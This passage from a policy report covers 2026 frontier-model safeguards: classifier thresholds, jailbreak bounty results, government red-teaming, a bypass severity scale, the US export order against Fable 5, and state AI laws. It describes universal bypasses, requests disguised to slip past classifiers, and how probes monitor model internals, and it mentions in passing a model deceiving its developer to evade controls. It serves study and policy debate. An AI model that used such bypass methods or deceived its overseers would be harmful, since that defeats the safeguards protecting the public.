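- **Benign use**, such as debugging or installing security updates, which the classifiers should let through.

Anthropic says it will block the high-risk category on Fable 5 until it can better restrict access to users it knows are legitimate. The industry addresses this problem with tiered access. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), Fable 5 and Mythos 5 have the same weights. Anyone can use Fable 5, which has extra classifiers for cybersecurity and biology, while Mythos 5 runs without the relevant safeguards for a small number of partners, at first those that defend critical software. By September, Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) described the partners for Mythos 5.1, the successor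 to Mythos 5, as working in areas such as cybersecurity and the life sciences.

This arrangement depends much more on the account check. A stolen password for a vetted company's account is more useful to an attacker than one for an ordinary account, which is why the Frontier Model Forum suggests that developers might require such customers to follow good security practices. The arrangement also excludes competent people outside the programme. CyberScoop's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic’s Mythos, Fable* reports complaints from security professionals that Fable 5 blocked much of their routine defensive work. A law requiring strict filters for the public would also need to specify who qualifies for an exception, and whether a company or a public body decides.

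### The threshold and the safety margin

A classifier scores each request, and the provider blocks those that score above a chosen threshold. Lowering the threshold blocks more dangerous requests but also more harmless ones, because their scores overlap. For example, a student's question about nerve agents can score higher than a carefully worded request for help making one. Better training can reduce the overlap, but moving the threshold reduces one kind of error only by increasing the other.

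Anthropic deliberately blocks some requests that it believes are probably harmless. It calls these requests the "safety margin", and a request has to look very clearly safe to fall outside it. The company made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. It accepted that false positives would frustrate users so that it could release the model's other abilities widely. The margin also limits the damage from some jailbreaks, which are ways of prompting a model that defeat its safeguards. A weak jailbreak may get a harmless request in the margin past the filter without reaching anything dangerous.

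Anthropic took that view of the incident behind the June order. Amazon researchers had got Fable 5 to identify software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic found that several less capable models could identify the same flaws, and that every model it tested could write the same demonstration. It still trained a new classifier, which blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but causes more false alarms during ordinary coding and debugging.

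When Fable 5's filters block a harmless request by mistake, Anthropic passes it to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, so the user gets a weaker answer rather than none. This makes a wide margin easier to tolerate, but only for a provider that has a second model good enough for the work and safe enough to need fewer filters. Anthropic reports that it again chose a wide margin for Fable 5.1 because of the model's greater cyber abilities. Fable 5.1's filters produce fewer false positives than Fable 5's did at launch, apparently because the classifiers have improved, but they are still more likely to trigger than those of Opus 5, another current model.

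### Anthropic's two classifier studies

Anthropic has published more detailed measurements of its filters than most developers, though its own staff produced nearly all of them. Sharma and colleagues (2025) tested filters against questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The company invited 405 people to attack the system, and about 183 actively took part. It offered up to $15,000 for a universal bypass, a single technique that works on nearly all dangerous questions in a field. The attackers spent an estimated 4,720 hours (plausible range about 3,200 to 7,400) trying to get answers to ten test questions.

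None of the 113 reports in the study by Sharma and colleagues contained answers to all ten questions with even half the detail that an unprotected model would give. When the standard was raised to similar detail, no report contained more than five answers, and the most successful participant reached six by combining several reports. Partial success may not be enough for a complicated task. If making a weapon took ten steps and an attacker had a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each, the chance of getting all ten would be about 0.6%. The study offers this kind of model only as an illustration, since real steps differ in difficulty and an attacker can look elsewhere for missing answers.

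The filters in that exercise also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, so no company could have sold the service. Sharma and colleagues then built a version that needed less computation and was trained to block only chemical weapons information. It raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 real conversations and increased the computation needed to run the model by 23.7%. In automated tests it stopped over 95% of attacks, compared with 14% for the model alone. Those are good results, but the thousands of hours of human attacks were on the earlier system. A version of the improved filters that covered all four weapon types refused about 1.74% of ordinary traffic.

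*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) addresses a weakness in this design. Some attackers had disguised their requests so that neither the prompt nor the answer looked harmful on its own, so the new system judges each answer together with its prompt. Such disguises can also make the model less accurate. On a set of difficult science questions, one disguise cut a Claude model's score from 74% to 32% and another cut it to 49%, so an attacker who gets through may get worse answers.

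Checking every conversation this way takes more compute, so Cunningham and colleagues added a probe as a first stage. The probe is a simple formula that checks the model's internal calculations for signs of harmful content while the model writes. The model does these calculations anyway, so the probe adds almost no compute. In a month-long trial on real traffic, it sent about 5.5% of conversations to a full classifier. Anthropic's cybersecurity filters for Fable 5 use the same two stages.

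The table gives results for four successive systems. A bypass is "high-risk" if it got the system to answer more than five of eight test questions with at least half the detail an unprotected model gives.

| System | High-risk bypasses found | Attempts | Ordinary traffic refused | Computing cost (older system = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older system, separate input and output classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% | 100 |
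| One classifier for prompt and answer together | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Cheap classifier first, then a stronger one | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% | 28 |
| Probe first, then a classifier | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

The fall in cost is the best-supported result. If the older system still added about 25% to the cost of running the model, as it did in the 2025 study, the newest would add roughly 1%. Cost is therefore no longer a strong objection to requiring filters, at least for a company that can build filters this good.

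The gain in security over the previous version is less certain. At that version's rate of discovery, 198,000 attempts would have produced about two high-risk bypasses, so finding only one in the newest system is weak evidence of improvement. Nobody found a universal bypass of the newest system in about 1,700 hours, but according to a footnote, experts outside the bounty programme found universal bypasses of the previous version, with substantial effort and automated tools. The improvement in refusals also depends on the baseline. Cunningham and colleagues compare their refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% from 2025, but the older system in their table had a rate of only 0.073%.

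### What government testers found

Government tests of these safeguards have had less reassuring results. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a state body, tests frontier models, often before their release. In December 2025, a UK government summary of two years of the institute's work reported that it could bypass the safeguards of every system it had tested. However, the time it needed to find a universal bypass had risen from minutes to several hours between one generation of models and the next, roughly a fortyfold increase.

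In spring 2026 AISI examined the cybersecurity safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The Decoder reports that AISI's experts needed six hours to develop a universal bypass, which worked on every malicious request in OpenAI's test set, including multi-step tasks. OpenAI then updated its safeguards. According to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, a configuration problem prevented AISI from checking whether the final version of the safeguards worked, so there is no published independent confirmation of the fix.

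Fable 5's results look much better. SC Media reports that a public bounty programme produced about 100,000 attempts over an estimated 1,000 hours. None found a universal bypass, and only two bypasses worked on particular tasks. In Anthropic's own automated tests, attacks succeeded 5.4% of the time, compared with 56.6% for Opus 4.8, though the company says most of these tasks were simpler than real cyberattacks. The US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested Fable 5's safeguards before and after the June changes. Anthropic says CAISI's researchers agreed that the safeguards were "extraordinarily strong", but gives no figures from those tests.

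Six hours at the AI Security Institute (AISI) and 1,000 hours in a bounty programme are hard to compare because the models, attackers and tools all differed. Attackers' skill probably matters more than total hours. In February 2026, a month after Cunningham and colleagues published their study, AISI announced an automated technique that produces universal bypasses even against the best-defended systems. A regulator that relied on a company's bounty results could badly overestimate how long a well-equipped attacker would need. A legal test of "reasonable" safeguards would be more informative if it included attacks by an expert outside team and a second round of attacks after the company had made repairs.

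### Why most alarms are false

As with screening cloud customers' jobs, even a very accurate filter raises mostly false alarms when dangerous requests are rare. Suppose a hypothetical service receives 10 million requests a day, of which 100 are dangerous. Its filter catches 99% of the dangerous requests and wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless ones.

- Dangerous requests flagged: 100 × 0.99 = 99
- Harmless requests flagged: 9,999,900 × 0.001 ≈ 10,000
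- Share of flagged requests that are dangerous: 99 ÷ 10,099 ≈ 1%

A duty to block could be tolerable at these rates. The filter stops all but one of the day's dangerous requests and blocks one harmless request in a thousand, which the user can rephrase or, on a service like Fable 5, have answered by a weaker model. But chemists and security engineers trigger the filter far more often than people who ask for recipes. Sharma and colleagues found that refusals increased more on chemistry questions than on ordinary traffic.

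A duty to report every flagged request to the authorities would be much harder to defend. Police would receive about 10,000 reports a day, 99% of them about people who had done nothing wrong. At five minutes each, reviewing a day's reports would take about 840 hours, or a full working day for 105 analysts. They could easily miss the 99 real cases, and an innocent chemist might end up in a police file.

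Reporting becomes more practical if the provider first groups flags by account. Suppose the 10 million requests come from 500,000 accounts that send 20 each, and the provider reports only accounts with at least three flags in a day. Fewer than one harmless account a day would reach that number if false alarms occurred at random, but they cluster, since a security engineer, for example, may set off the filter all morning. Repeated flags therefore work best as a reason for a trained person to review the account, and a reporting duty could begin only once that person has found grounds for suspicion. The provider has to keep the traffic long enough for this review, so a workable reporting duty probably also requires a duty to retain traffic.

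The calculation also shows why a regulator needs to set both a minimum detection rate and a limit on false positives. A rule that required only a high detection rate would favour the 2025 prototype, which refused almost half of all traffic. Chinese standards already set quotas for both kinds of error. These errors are difficult to measure on real traffic, because nobody knows how many dangerous requests the filter missed. Even the 0.05% in the 2026 study is the share of all traffic that the system refused, including any requests it was right to refuse. Platforms that search for known abuse images can compare files with a list, but a dangerous prompt may be new each time.

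### Who runs the filter on another company's cloud

When a cloud marketplace hosts the model, one company no longer runs all the controls. The model's trained refusals come with its weights, but a classifier that reads only text can run wherever the text passes, so the host, a reseller or the app builder could each add one. Some of these classifiers are freely available, such as Google's ShieldGemma and Meta's Llama Guard, so a host can filter an open-weight model even when its developer has no part in the service.

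A probe, by contrast, needs the model's internal calculations, so it has to run where the model runs. On Amazon Bedrock, the model runs inside accounts that Anthropic cannot access. Anthropic would design and train the probe, but Amazon would presumably have to operate it and install each new version. On Microsoft's cloud, where Anthropic apparently runs its own models, Anthropic could also operate and update the probe itself.

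Account review is divided in the same way. Anthropic says its retention and access policies for its most capable models "follow the model" onto other companies' platforms. But on Bedrock, AWS itself now stores and reviews the traffic. If an attacker splits requests between Bedrock and Anthropic's own API, neither company can see the whole pattern unless they share information about suspicious accounts.

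A filtering duty would therefore have to bind both companies. The model provider knows how the model fails and can retrain the classifier, while the host controls the machines and knows the account holder. A duty on the provider alone could require a filter that it cannot switch on in someone else's data centre, and a duty on the host alone could leave the host running an outdated filter. Updates may also take time to reach every copy. Anthropic restored Fable 5 with its new classifier on its own services first, on 1 July 2026, and promised to follow on Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds "as quickly as possible".

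### A scale for the severity of bypasses

No safeguard described here is impossible to bypass, so a regulator also has to decide which bypasses matter. Developers and governments have had no common way to describe how serious one is. Anthropic is now drafting a scale for cybersecurity with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. Its Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) levels run from CJS-0, which is merely informational, to CJS-4, which is critical, and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. The level depends on the sum of four scores:

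- **Capability gain:** how far the bypass takes an attacker beyond the tools already available.
- **Breadth:** how many different targets or types of attack it works on.
- **Ease of weaponization:** how little effort and skill an attacker needs to turn it into a working attack.
- **Discoverability:** how easily an attacker could find or obtain the technique.

A bypass with no capability gain is rated CJS-0 regardless of its other scores. Otherwise, the sum of the scores sets the minimum level, which assessors may raise, for instance if no quick repair exists. For the most severe bypasses, Anthropic promises to start deploying preliminary countermeasures as soon as it confirms the severity.

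A regulator could attach duties to these levels, such as requiring companies to report a CJS-3 bypass within a day, repair a CJS-2 within a month and only record anything lower. It could also limit orders to suspend a model to CJS-4 bypasses. The Amazon finding of June 2026 would probably have scored near the bottom, if Anthropic is right that every model it tested could produce the same demonstration. With an agreed scale, the company and the government could at least have argued about the finding's score rather than whether the model was safe.

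The draft would need changes before a law could rely on it. It covers only cybersecurity, while the published classifier studies concern weapons such as nerve agents. It also leaves open who decides when a developer and an outside tester disagree about a rating. If a CJS-3 rating triggered legal duties, the developer would have a reason to choose CJS-2 instead. The discoverability score creates another awkward incentive. A technique scores zero while a trusted researcher keeps it secret and the maximum once it is public, so publication can raise a flaw's official severity even though the flaw has not changed.

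Capability gain causes the hardest problem for a regulator, because it depends on what other tools can do at the time. Anthropic gives the example of Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A bypass that let a model discover the flaw before anyone else would have been serious, but the same bypass would rate CJS-0 today because every scanner detects the flaw. The lower score makes sense when defenders have caught up. But if a rival releases an equally capable model with weaker filters, each company's bypasses also score lower, even though the danger to the public has grown.

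## Executive power in the United States to cut off a model

The Commerce Department has forced a company to withdraw frontier models once, in June 2026, when it used export control law against Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 three days after their release. It lifted the restriction eighteen days later. No American statute expressly lets the executive recall a model. Officials relied instead on a law about sending goods and technical information abroad, and no court has decided whether that law applies to a chatbot's users.

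### From release to restoration

On Tuesday 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and the less restricted Mythos 5 to a small group of partners. Two days later, according to *Inside the whirlwind 24 hours* (Cai and Haslett, 2026), Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told the White House that users could get past Fable's safeguards. Amazon, an investor in Anthropic, was answering the administration's request for feedback, according to a person familiar with Amazon's discussions. Senior officials, including Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, then spent about 24 hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable voluntarily.

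Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Bloomberg saw a copy, and News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) quotes it. The letter required Anthropic to have a licence to export or transfer either of two models "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located". It threatened civil and criminal penalties and gave no reason for the restriction. The law firm HSF Kramer (2026) says Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply.

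In export law, a foreign person is roughly anyone who is neither an American citizen nor a lawful permanent resident. The order therefore covered a customer in Paris, a French student in Boston and some of Anthropic's own researchers. Because Anthropic could not verify nationality, it shut off both models for everyone that night. R Street, a free-market think tank, doubts that any provider could enforce such a rule over an API. Users can disguise their location with a virtual private network, and nothing in the order stopped an American from forwarding the model's answers to a foreigner. HSF Kramer notes that Anthropic later changed its privacy policy to say it may collect data on citizenship and nationality. If it collects that data, Americans might keep access under a future order of this kind, but Anthropic would have to check the nationality of a very large number of people.

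Talks began at once, and Anthropic's technical staff met Commerce officials on 15 June. On 26 June a second letter removed Mythos 5's licence requirement for a list of approved organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees (quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*, 2026). *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that the list included more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. Fable 5, the model ordinary customers used, remained restricted. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time".

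He withdrew the controls altogether on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* quotes his explanation, which refers to an evaluation of the "diversion risks now presented" by the models. By 30 June, Anthropic had trained a new classifier to block the reported bypass. It had also promised the government, among other things, early access to important new models and their safeguards, prompt warning of serious bypasses, and staff and computing power for joint research. Anthropic presents these promises as voluntary and partly a continuation of older work. But the letter of 26 June had already cited its commitment to work with the government on standards and releases, so the promises probably helped to end the restriction.

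### The dispute over the bypass

David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, gave the fullest version of the government's case, according to Rozenshtein (2026) in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*. Sacks said a trusted partner of both sides had shown that the bypass enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". He said officials asked Anthropic to fix the fault or withdraw the model, and that the company refused, putting a consumer product ahead of safety. A senior official made a similar charge to Lawrence (2026) in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, criticizing the company's reaction as well as the fault itself.

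Anthropic called the bypass narrow and the response disproportionate. In its later tests, weaker models reproduced what Fable had done, which supports that view. The company also warned that nearly all new releases would stop if the government applied the same standard to everyone. R Street cites an outside security researcher who had read the findings and thought the order would hurt American defenders more than attackers.

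Anthropic has published more specific evidence than the government, which has released no technical findings, but Anthropic also has the most to lose. At a House hearing in July, Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, denied that a phone call from Jassy had prompted the order and said it rested on "our evaluation of the risks", according to S&P Global (2026). When members pressed him on who had made that evaluation, he pointed to CAISI, the department's own testing body. Anthropic says CAISI's researchers found even the original safeguards extraordinarily strong. Both statements could be true, since strong safeguards can still have one serious flaw, but outsiders cannot tell without CAISI's results.

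The two complaints also differ in law. Export rules allow controls because a technology might reach a hostile user, but do not provide for them because a company was slow to cooperate, although a refusal to repair a fault could be evidence that the risk would continue. Many people suspected the government's motives, partly because it reportedly planned no similar restriction on other models with comparable hacking abilities, and partly because the Pentagon had been in open conflict with Anthropic since February.

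### Whether answering a prompt is an export

Lutnick's order took the form of an "is informed" letter, which lets BIS tell a single company, privately and in writing, that a particular export now needs a licence. The letter takes effect immediately, without the public comment period that usually precedes a new regulation. For example, if BIS suspects that a factory in Shanghai works for the Chinese military, it can write to the American firm about to ship a machine there. Kessler told the House that such letters, unlike licence applications, don't need sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) describes these letters as familiar in the chip trade, where they concern particular counterparties, but calls the breadth of this one unprecedented.

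*Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Mayer Brown, sets out the two provisions that the letter cites. Under 15 C.F.R. 744.22(b), BIS may require a licence where it sees an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in certain countries, such as China and Russia. The firm accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities give that concern some factual basis. But a provision about a few countries' intelligence services is an odd basis for cutting off users elsewhere, such as a software team in Toronto, and the firm knows of no precedent for using it against every foreign person.

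The other provision, 50 U.S.C. 4817(b)(1), authorises interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. It looks like a better basis for a worldwide rule, because it depends on how important the technology is rather than who is buying it. Commerce would still have to show that the models legally count as "technology" and that letting someone use them is an export.

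The law defines technology as information necessary for developing, producing or using some other item. Commerce did not say which item it meant. It also did not make clear which of three possible things was leaving the country.

| What counts as the export | Whom a control would reach | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The model weights | Anyone who receives a copy, including foreign staff who work with them | Ordinary users never receive the weights |
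| Certain answers, such as working attack code | Foreign users who obtain those answers | The letter names no category of answer |
| Any use of the running model | Every foreign user | BIS has long treated remote use of software as a service |

Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, considers the government's framework "facially plausible", though he is much less sure of its application. It most clearly fits model weights. Some answers might also qualify, because they could contain information needed to develop or use hacking tools that are already controlled. Commerce could then defend a ban on all foreign use as a precaution, arguing that if it can't trust Fable's filters to block the dangerous answers, it has to block every answer. On that argument, the legality of the order depends largely on how good the filters were, which the two sides dispute.

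He wrote on 15 June, before the text of the letter became public, and that text makes his argument harder to sustain. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, written after Bloomberg published the letter, points out that the letter never mentions particular answers. It imposes the licence requirement on the models themselves.

The essay's main objection concerns the deemed-export rule. If a company in California shows a controlled chip design to a French engineer in its own office, the law treats that as an export to France. But the rule applies only to a "release" of technology or source code. When the same engineer asks Fable a question, she receives an answer but does not see the weights, architecture or code. BIS explained in 2016 that potential access alone does not release a technology, because the technology stays hidden. Mayer Brown adds that three BIS advisory opinions,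 from 2009, 2011 and 2014, treated remote use of cloud software as outside export control, and that all three were still on the bureau's website when the letter went out.

Commerce's best reply is probably to point to distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on a stronger model's answers to huge numbers of questions. Anthropic itself has accused Chinese laboratories of doing this to its models. If enough answers can transfer a model's abilities, using the model begins to look like a slow release of the technology. The Harvard essay responds with a software analogy. Engineers can sometimes reconstruct human-readable source code from the object code that a computer runs, but the deemed-export rule still excludes object code.

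The analogy isn't perfect, since distillation may be easier to automate and Anthropic's own complaints suggest that the risk is more than theoretical. But distillation requires asking a model a great many questions, so the risk is a much better reason to limit bulk use or ban suspected laboratories than to ban one engineer who wants help with a bug.

Anthropic might also have relied on 15 C.F.R. 734.7, which exempts software that is already widely available. Commerce could require an export license for Fable 5 only if using the model counts as releasing it, but in that case Anthropic had already released it widely to the public before the letter arrived. The exemption would not help with Mythos 5, which had only a few chosen users.

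Commerce's legal case was strongest where foreigners handle the model's weights. That includes Anthropic's foreign researchers, and presumably any copy that a host runs in a data centre abroad. Yet the researchers were among the first people Commerce exempted on 26 June, perhaps because Anthropic needed them to fix the fault. That left the control on ordinary use, where the legal case is weakest. The Remote Access Security Act, still before Congress, raises the same doubt about Commerce's authority over ordinary use as it does about its authority over rented chips.

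### The lawsuit that ended without a ruling

Legion, an Anthropic customer in San Jose that makes software for lawyers, brought the only known court challenge to the order. Its developers in Canada had lost access to Fable 5 overnight. NDTV's *Legal Tech Firm Sues US Over Order Limiting Foreign Access* reports that the company sued in federal court in Washington on 23 June, calling the harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential". It asked the judge to set the order aside and planned to seek a temporary block. Legion argued that the government had exceeded its powers under the Export Control Reform Act, among other statutes, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026). Business Standard's *AI startup sues US over export curbs on Anthropic's advanced models* reports that Legion's founder, Arthur Rothrock, told Bloomberg the government could do the same to OpenAI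 or any other company.

Sawicki (2026), in *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted*, reported on 7 July that Legion had dropped the case within about a week of the order's withdrawal. The judge never ruled on whether use is an export. Anthropic had not joined the suit and publicly thanked the administration for working to settle the matter. HSF Kramer concludes that negotiation may serve a company better than litigation. That may well be right for a single company, but it leaves the legal theory untested. A provider that loses its main product has a strong reason to settle within weeks, and courts seldom decide such a case that quickly.

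### Other powers the president could try

Commerce could still use export law but publish a general rule. Its control list sorts goods and technologies into numbered categories, and Mayer Brown suggests using a temporary category, 0Y521, to set technical thresholds for models of concern, so that every developer would know the limits. The rescinded AI Diffusion Rule had included a category for model weights. A new category would address the complaint that Commerce had singled out one company, but it would not by itself make remote use of a model an export.

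The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) may avoid that difficulty. It lets a president who has declared a national emergency restrict many dealings in which foreigners have an interest. The Harvard essay notes that the Treasury's sanctions on Russia already cover some cloud services, so the government would not need to prove that anything had been "released". But the Berman Amendment exempts "informational materials" from the act, and Legion argued that Fable and its answers qualify.

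That argument is open to doubt because the Treasury's sanctions rules protect material that already exists, whereas a model writes its answer after the customer asks. A French reader would have a fairly secure right to buy a published collection of Fable's essays, but a less secure right to commission a new one, since the government could call that a service. The Treasury would also have to act more openly, because it has no direct equivalent of the "is informed" letter.

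Executive Order 13873 is a poor legal basis for cutting off Fable. It declared an emergency over foreign adversaries who exploit weaknesses in American information technology and communications, and it is usually applied to equipment or software coming into the country, whereas Fable is supplied from the United States to users abroad. The order also requires officials to identify particular countries or persons as adversaries, so it would not justify excluding users in Canada or France.

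President Biden's Executive Order 14110, which Trump later revoked, used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 industrial mobilisation law, to make developers report on their most powerful models. According to Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026), the reports were to cover safety tests, including whether testers could trick a model into ignoring its safeguards. If the duty had still applied in 2026, the government might have learned about a bypass earlier and through a regular channel. But requiring reports does not let officials stop a release. The act's best-known power, to put government orders ahead of other customers', would help the government obtain a model rather than deny it to others. Republicans and much of the industry called even the reporting duty an overreach. Axios reported in July that Trump had not invoked the act for AI himself.

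None of these laws makes it easy to withdraw a model from everyone. IEEPA is probably the strongest against foreign users, but it would do little about a dangerous American user.

### Voluntary review and the launch of GPT-5.6

Ten days before the letter to Anthropic, Trump had signed Executive Order 14409, which set up voluntary cooperation between AI developers and federal agencies. Developers of the most capable models may give agencies access for up to 30 days before release, so the agencies can test for hacking abilities and other dangers. Developers and agencies can also agree on "trusted partners" who get the model early. R Street reports that an earlier plan had allowed 90 days, and that Trump dropped it after industry leaders warned of losing ground to China.

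The order disclaims any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement", so critics accused the administration of breaking its own promise when it restricted Fable. Strictly read, the clause means only that this part of the order creates no such power, and the administration did not break it because Commerce was using a different law. Companies could still reasonably have expected the government not to impose such a restriction. Anthropic had given the government a preview of its model before release, but this did not prevent the restriction.

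The administration next turned to OpenAI, which had planned to open GPT-5.6 to everyone, and asked it to stagger the release and approve access customer by customer, according to *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* (Stan, 2026). On 26 June, the day of the second Anthropic letter, OpenAI launched a preview for a small group whose names it had shared with the government. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced this as "bad news". The company called the arrangement a short-term step towards a repeatable process. OpenAI released the model widely in July, after further talks, and Altman then described the process as very productive.

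No published order required any of this. OpenAI could have refused, but it had just watched a competitor lose its newest product for two weeks. A request is easy for the government to make in these circumstances, because it needs no legal theory and leaves no decision for a court to review.

In mid-July, CNBC reported that officials had begun deciding which companies could use the newest models, a choice previously made by Anthropic and OpenAI. The report, reprinted as *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), relies on two unnamed sources, and a White House official told CNBC that the government does not approve releases. In early August the administration reportedly completed the detailed framework for voluntary review but kept it secret, so outsiders can't see which models it covers, what the tests are or how a company could contest a result.

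A more public arrangement followed in September, when Trump and the heads of six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a White House accord on internal controls, outside auditors and board oversight, according to the Associated Press. The accord is voluntary and legally unenforceable. It covers how companies supervise themselves, not when the government may hold back a model.

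### The charge of de facto licensing

The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) argues that these steps together amount to a licensing system that Congress never authorised. The centre is a left-leaning think tank, but R Street, on the right, made much the same complaint in June. Both worry about favouritism. The centre suggests that an administration using secret criteria could give one political party early access to a powerful model before an election and refuse it to the other. It does not deny the danger that officials saw in Mythos, and it concedes that the June restriction may have been legitimate. It wants Congress to create a temporary power to restrict models, with disclosure and review by the courts.

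The administration replies that its framework is voluntary and that it neither approved nor disapproved the release of GPT-5.6. That appears to describe the formal rules correctly, but Kessler's testimony makes it less reassuring. When Ami Bera, a Democratic congressman, asked him how the government could make the next developer come forward, Kessler answered that developers who ignored the order's procedure now knew about the bureau's "tools at our disposal" for restricting their models.

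The critics seem right about the pressure, though "licensing" is not quite the right word. A normal licensing system has published criteria and a right of appeal. Developers in 2026 have had neither, and Lutnick's reservation in the June letter shows that they also can't rely on an approval once they have it. CAISI could also struggle to test several companies' models thoroughly within 30 days on its current budget. Axios puts that budget at $15 million a year and cites an estimate that the agency needs $84 million to carry out the administration's own AI plan.

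A parallel dispute suggests how judges might treat a future order. In February and March 2026, after Anthropic refused to allow certain military uses of its models, the government declared the company a "supply chain risk", told federal agencies to stop using its products and barred defence contractors from dealing with it. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) called the administrative record behind those measures "slim". According to Kelley's *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’* (2026), the judge found that Anthropic's products posed no meaningful threat to national security and that the designation was unlawful retaliation.

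In September, a divided appeals court in Washington held that national security concerns justified the Pentagon in excluding Claude from its supply chain, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Denies Anthropic's Security Risk Suit Against DOD*. These cases are about government purchasing, where the government has far more freedom than it has over the public's access to a product. They still suggest that the outcome of a challenge to an export order could depend on the evidence in the file and on the court that hears it (Legion had filed in Washington).

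### Uses of these powers since July

No second export order against a model has become public. But the letters are confidential, and the public learned of the first one because Anthropic had to explain why its service had stopped. A letter that only delayed a release might never become known.

Informal requests have continued. In September, the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold back models from British testers until it had made sure American systems were secure, according to Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). The UK's AI Security Institute has found serious faults in earlier models' safeguards, so a long delay could leave those faults in place longer. The BIS rule of November 2026 also extends the "is informed" letter to data centres. According to National Law Review, BIS can now tell a supplier that particular chips need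 a licence because a data centre might use them to serve companies from listed countries.

Anthropic objects to how the government used its power to block models in June, not to the power itself. In an October letter to California's governor, quoted in CNA's *Anthropic tells California governor courts should be able to block risky AI*, it proposed that officials who find a serious risk should have to ask a court for an order. A judge would then hear both sides before customers lost access. In the Fable case, the judge could have considered Amazon's findings and Anthropic's tests together. The procedure would need an emergency route, because a hearing that takes weeks is of little use if attackers are already exploiting a bypass.

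## American statutes and bills on frontier model safeguards

California, whose governor received Anthropic's proposal for court orders, already has a frontier AI law. The law mainly requires developers to publish their own safety plans and report serious incidents, and it does not expressly empower officials or judges to stop a model. New York and Illinois have passed similar laws. Two bills in Congress would let a federal department order a shutdown, but neither had passed by early December 2026.

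| What the company must do | State laws | Bills in Congress |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety plan | California, New York, Illinois | FRONTIER Act |
| Report serious incidents | For example, within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York | FRONTIER Act (72 hours), AI Kill Switch Act (15 days) |
| Submit to an outside audit | Illinois | FRONTIER Act |
| Keep a particular safeguard | None for frontier models; crisis protocols for companion chatbots | AI Kill Switch Act (the ability to shut down) |
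| Obey a shutdown order | None | Both |

### Safety plans and incident reports

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to developers that have trained a model using more than 10^26 operations, though most of its duties apply only to those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish and follow a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risk. The law defines this as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from one incident. The state attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for each violation.

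The duty to follow the framework gives voluntary safeguards some legal force. If a company commits in its framework to using a classifier for questions about biological weapons, it cannot quietly switch the classifier off. It can still rewrite the framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The duty also requires little of a company whose framework contains few commitments.

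New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, uses the same revenue threshold and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 also barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December on the condition that it be amended to remove this ban.

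That outcome fits a wider pattern described in *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of nine American and international frameworks by CSIS, a Washington think tank. It finds that the most demanding state proposals failed, while those that resemble existing industry practice became law. All nine frameworks include writing and publishing a safety plan, assessing risks and taking measures to reduce them, partly because large developers already do most of this.

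Officials could learn more from incident reports than from a published plan, but the definition of an incident is narrow. In California, it covers harm from a catastrophic risk, theft of weights or loss of control that injures someone, and a model that deceives its developer to evade controls. It does not cover a bypass of a safety classifier, so Anthropic apparently would not have had to tell California about the one Amazon found in June.

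### Outside audits

An audit can check whether a developer follows its own plan, or whether the plan is good enough. CSIS reports that Illinois's SB 315, approved in 2026, requires third-party assessment. Legislators in California and New York removed similar requirements from their bills, so developers there only have to disclose whether they used an outside assessor.

Two other California bills concern AI auditors. SB 813, as introduced in 2025, would have let the attorney general approve private bodies to certify AI models, and would have given certified developers some protection in lawsuits over harm. AB 1405 would require auditors to register with the state and follow independence rules. Neither bill prescribes a filter or appears in CSIS's comparison of state frontier laws, which runs to June 2026.

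### The crisis protocols for companion chatbots

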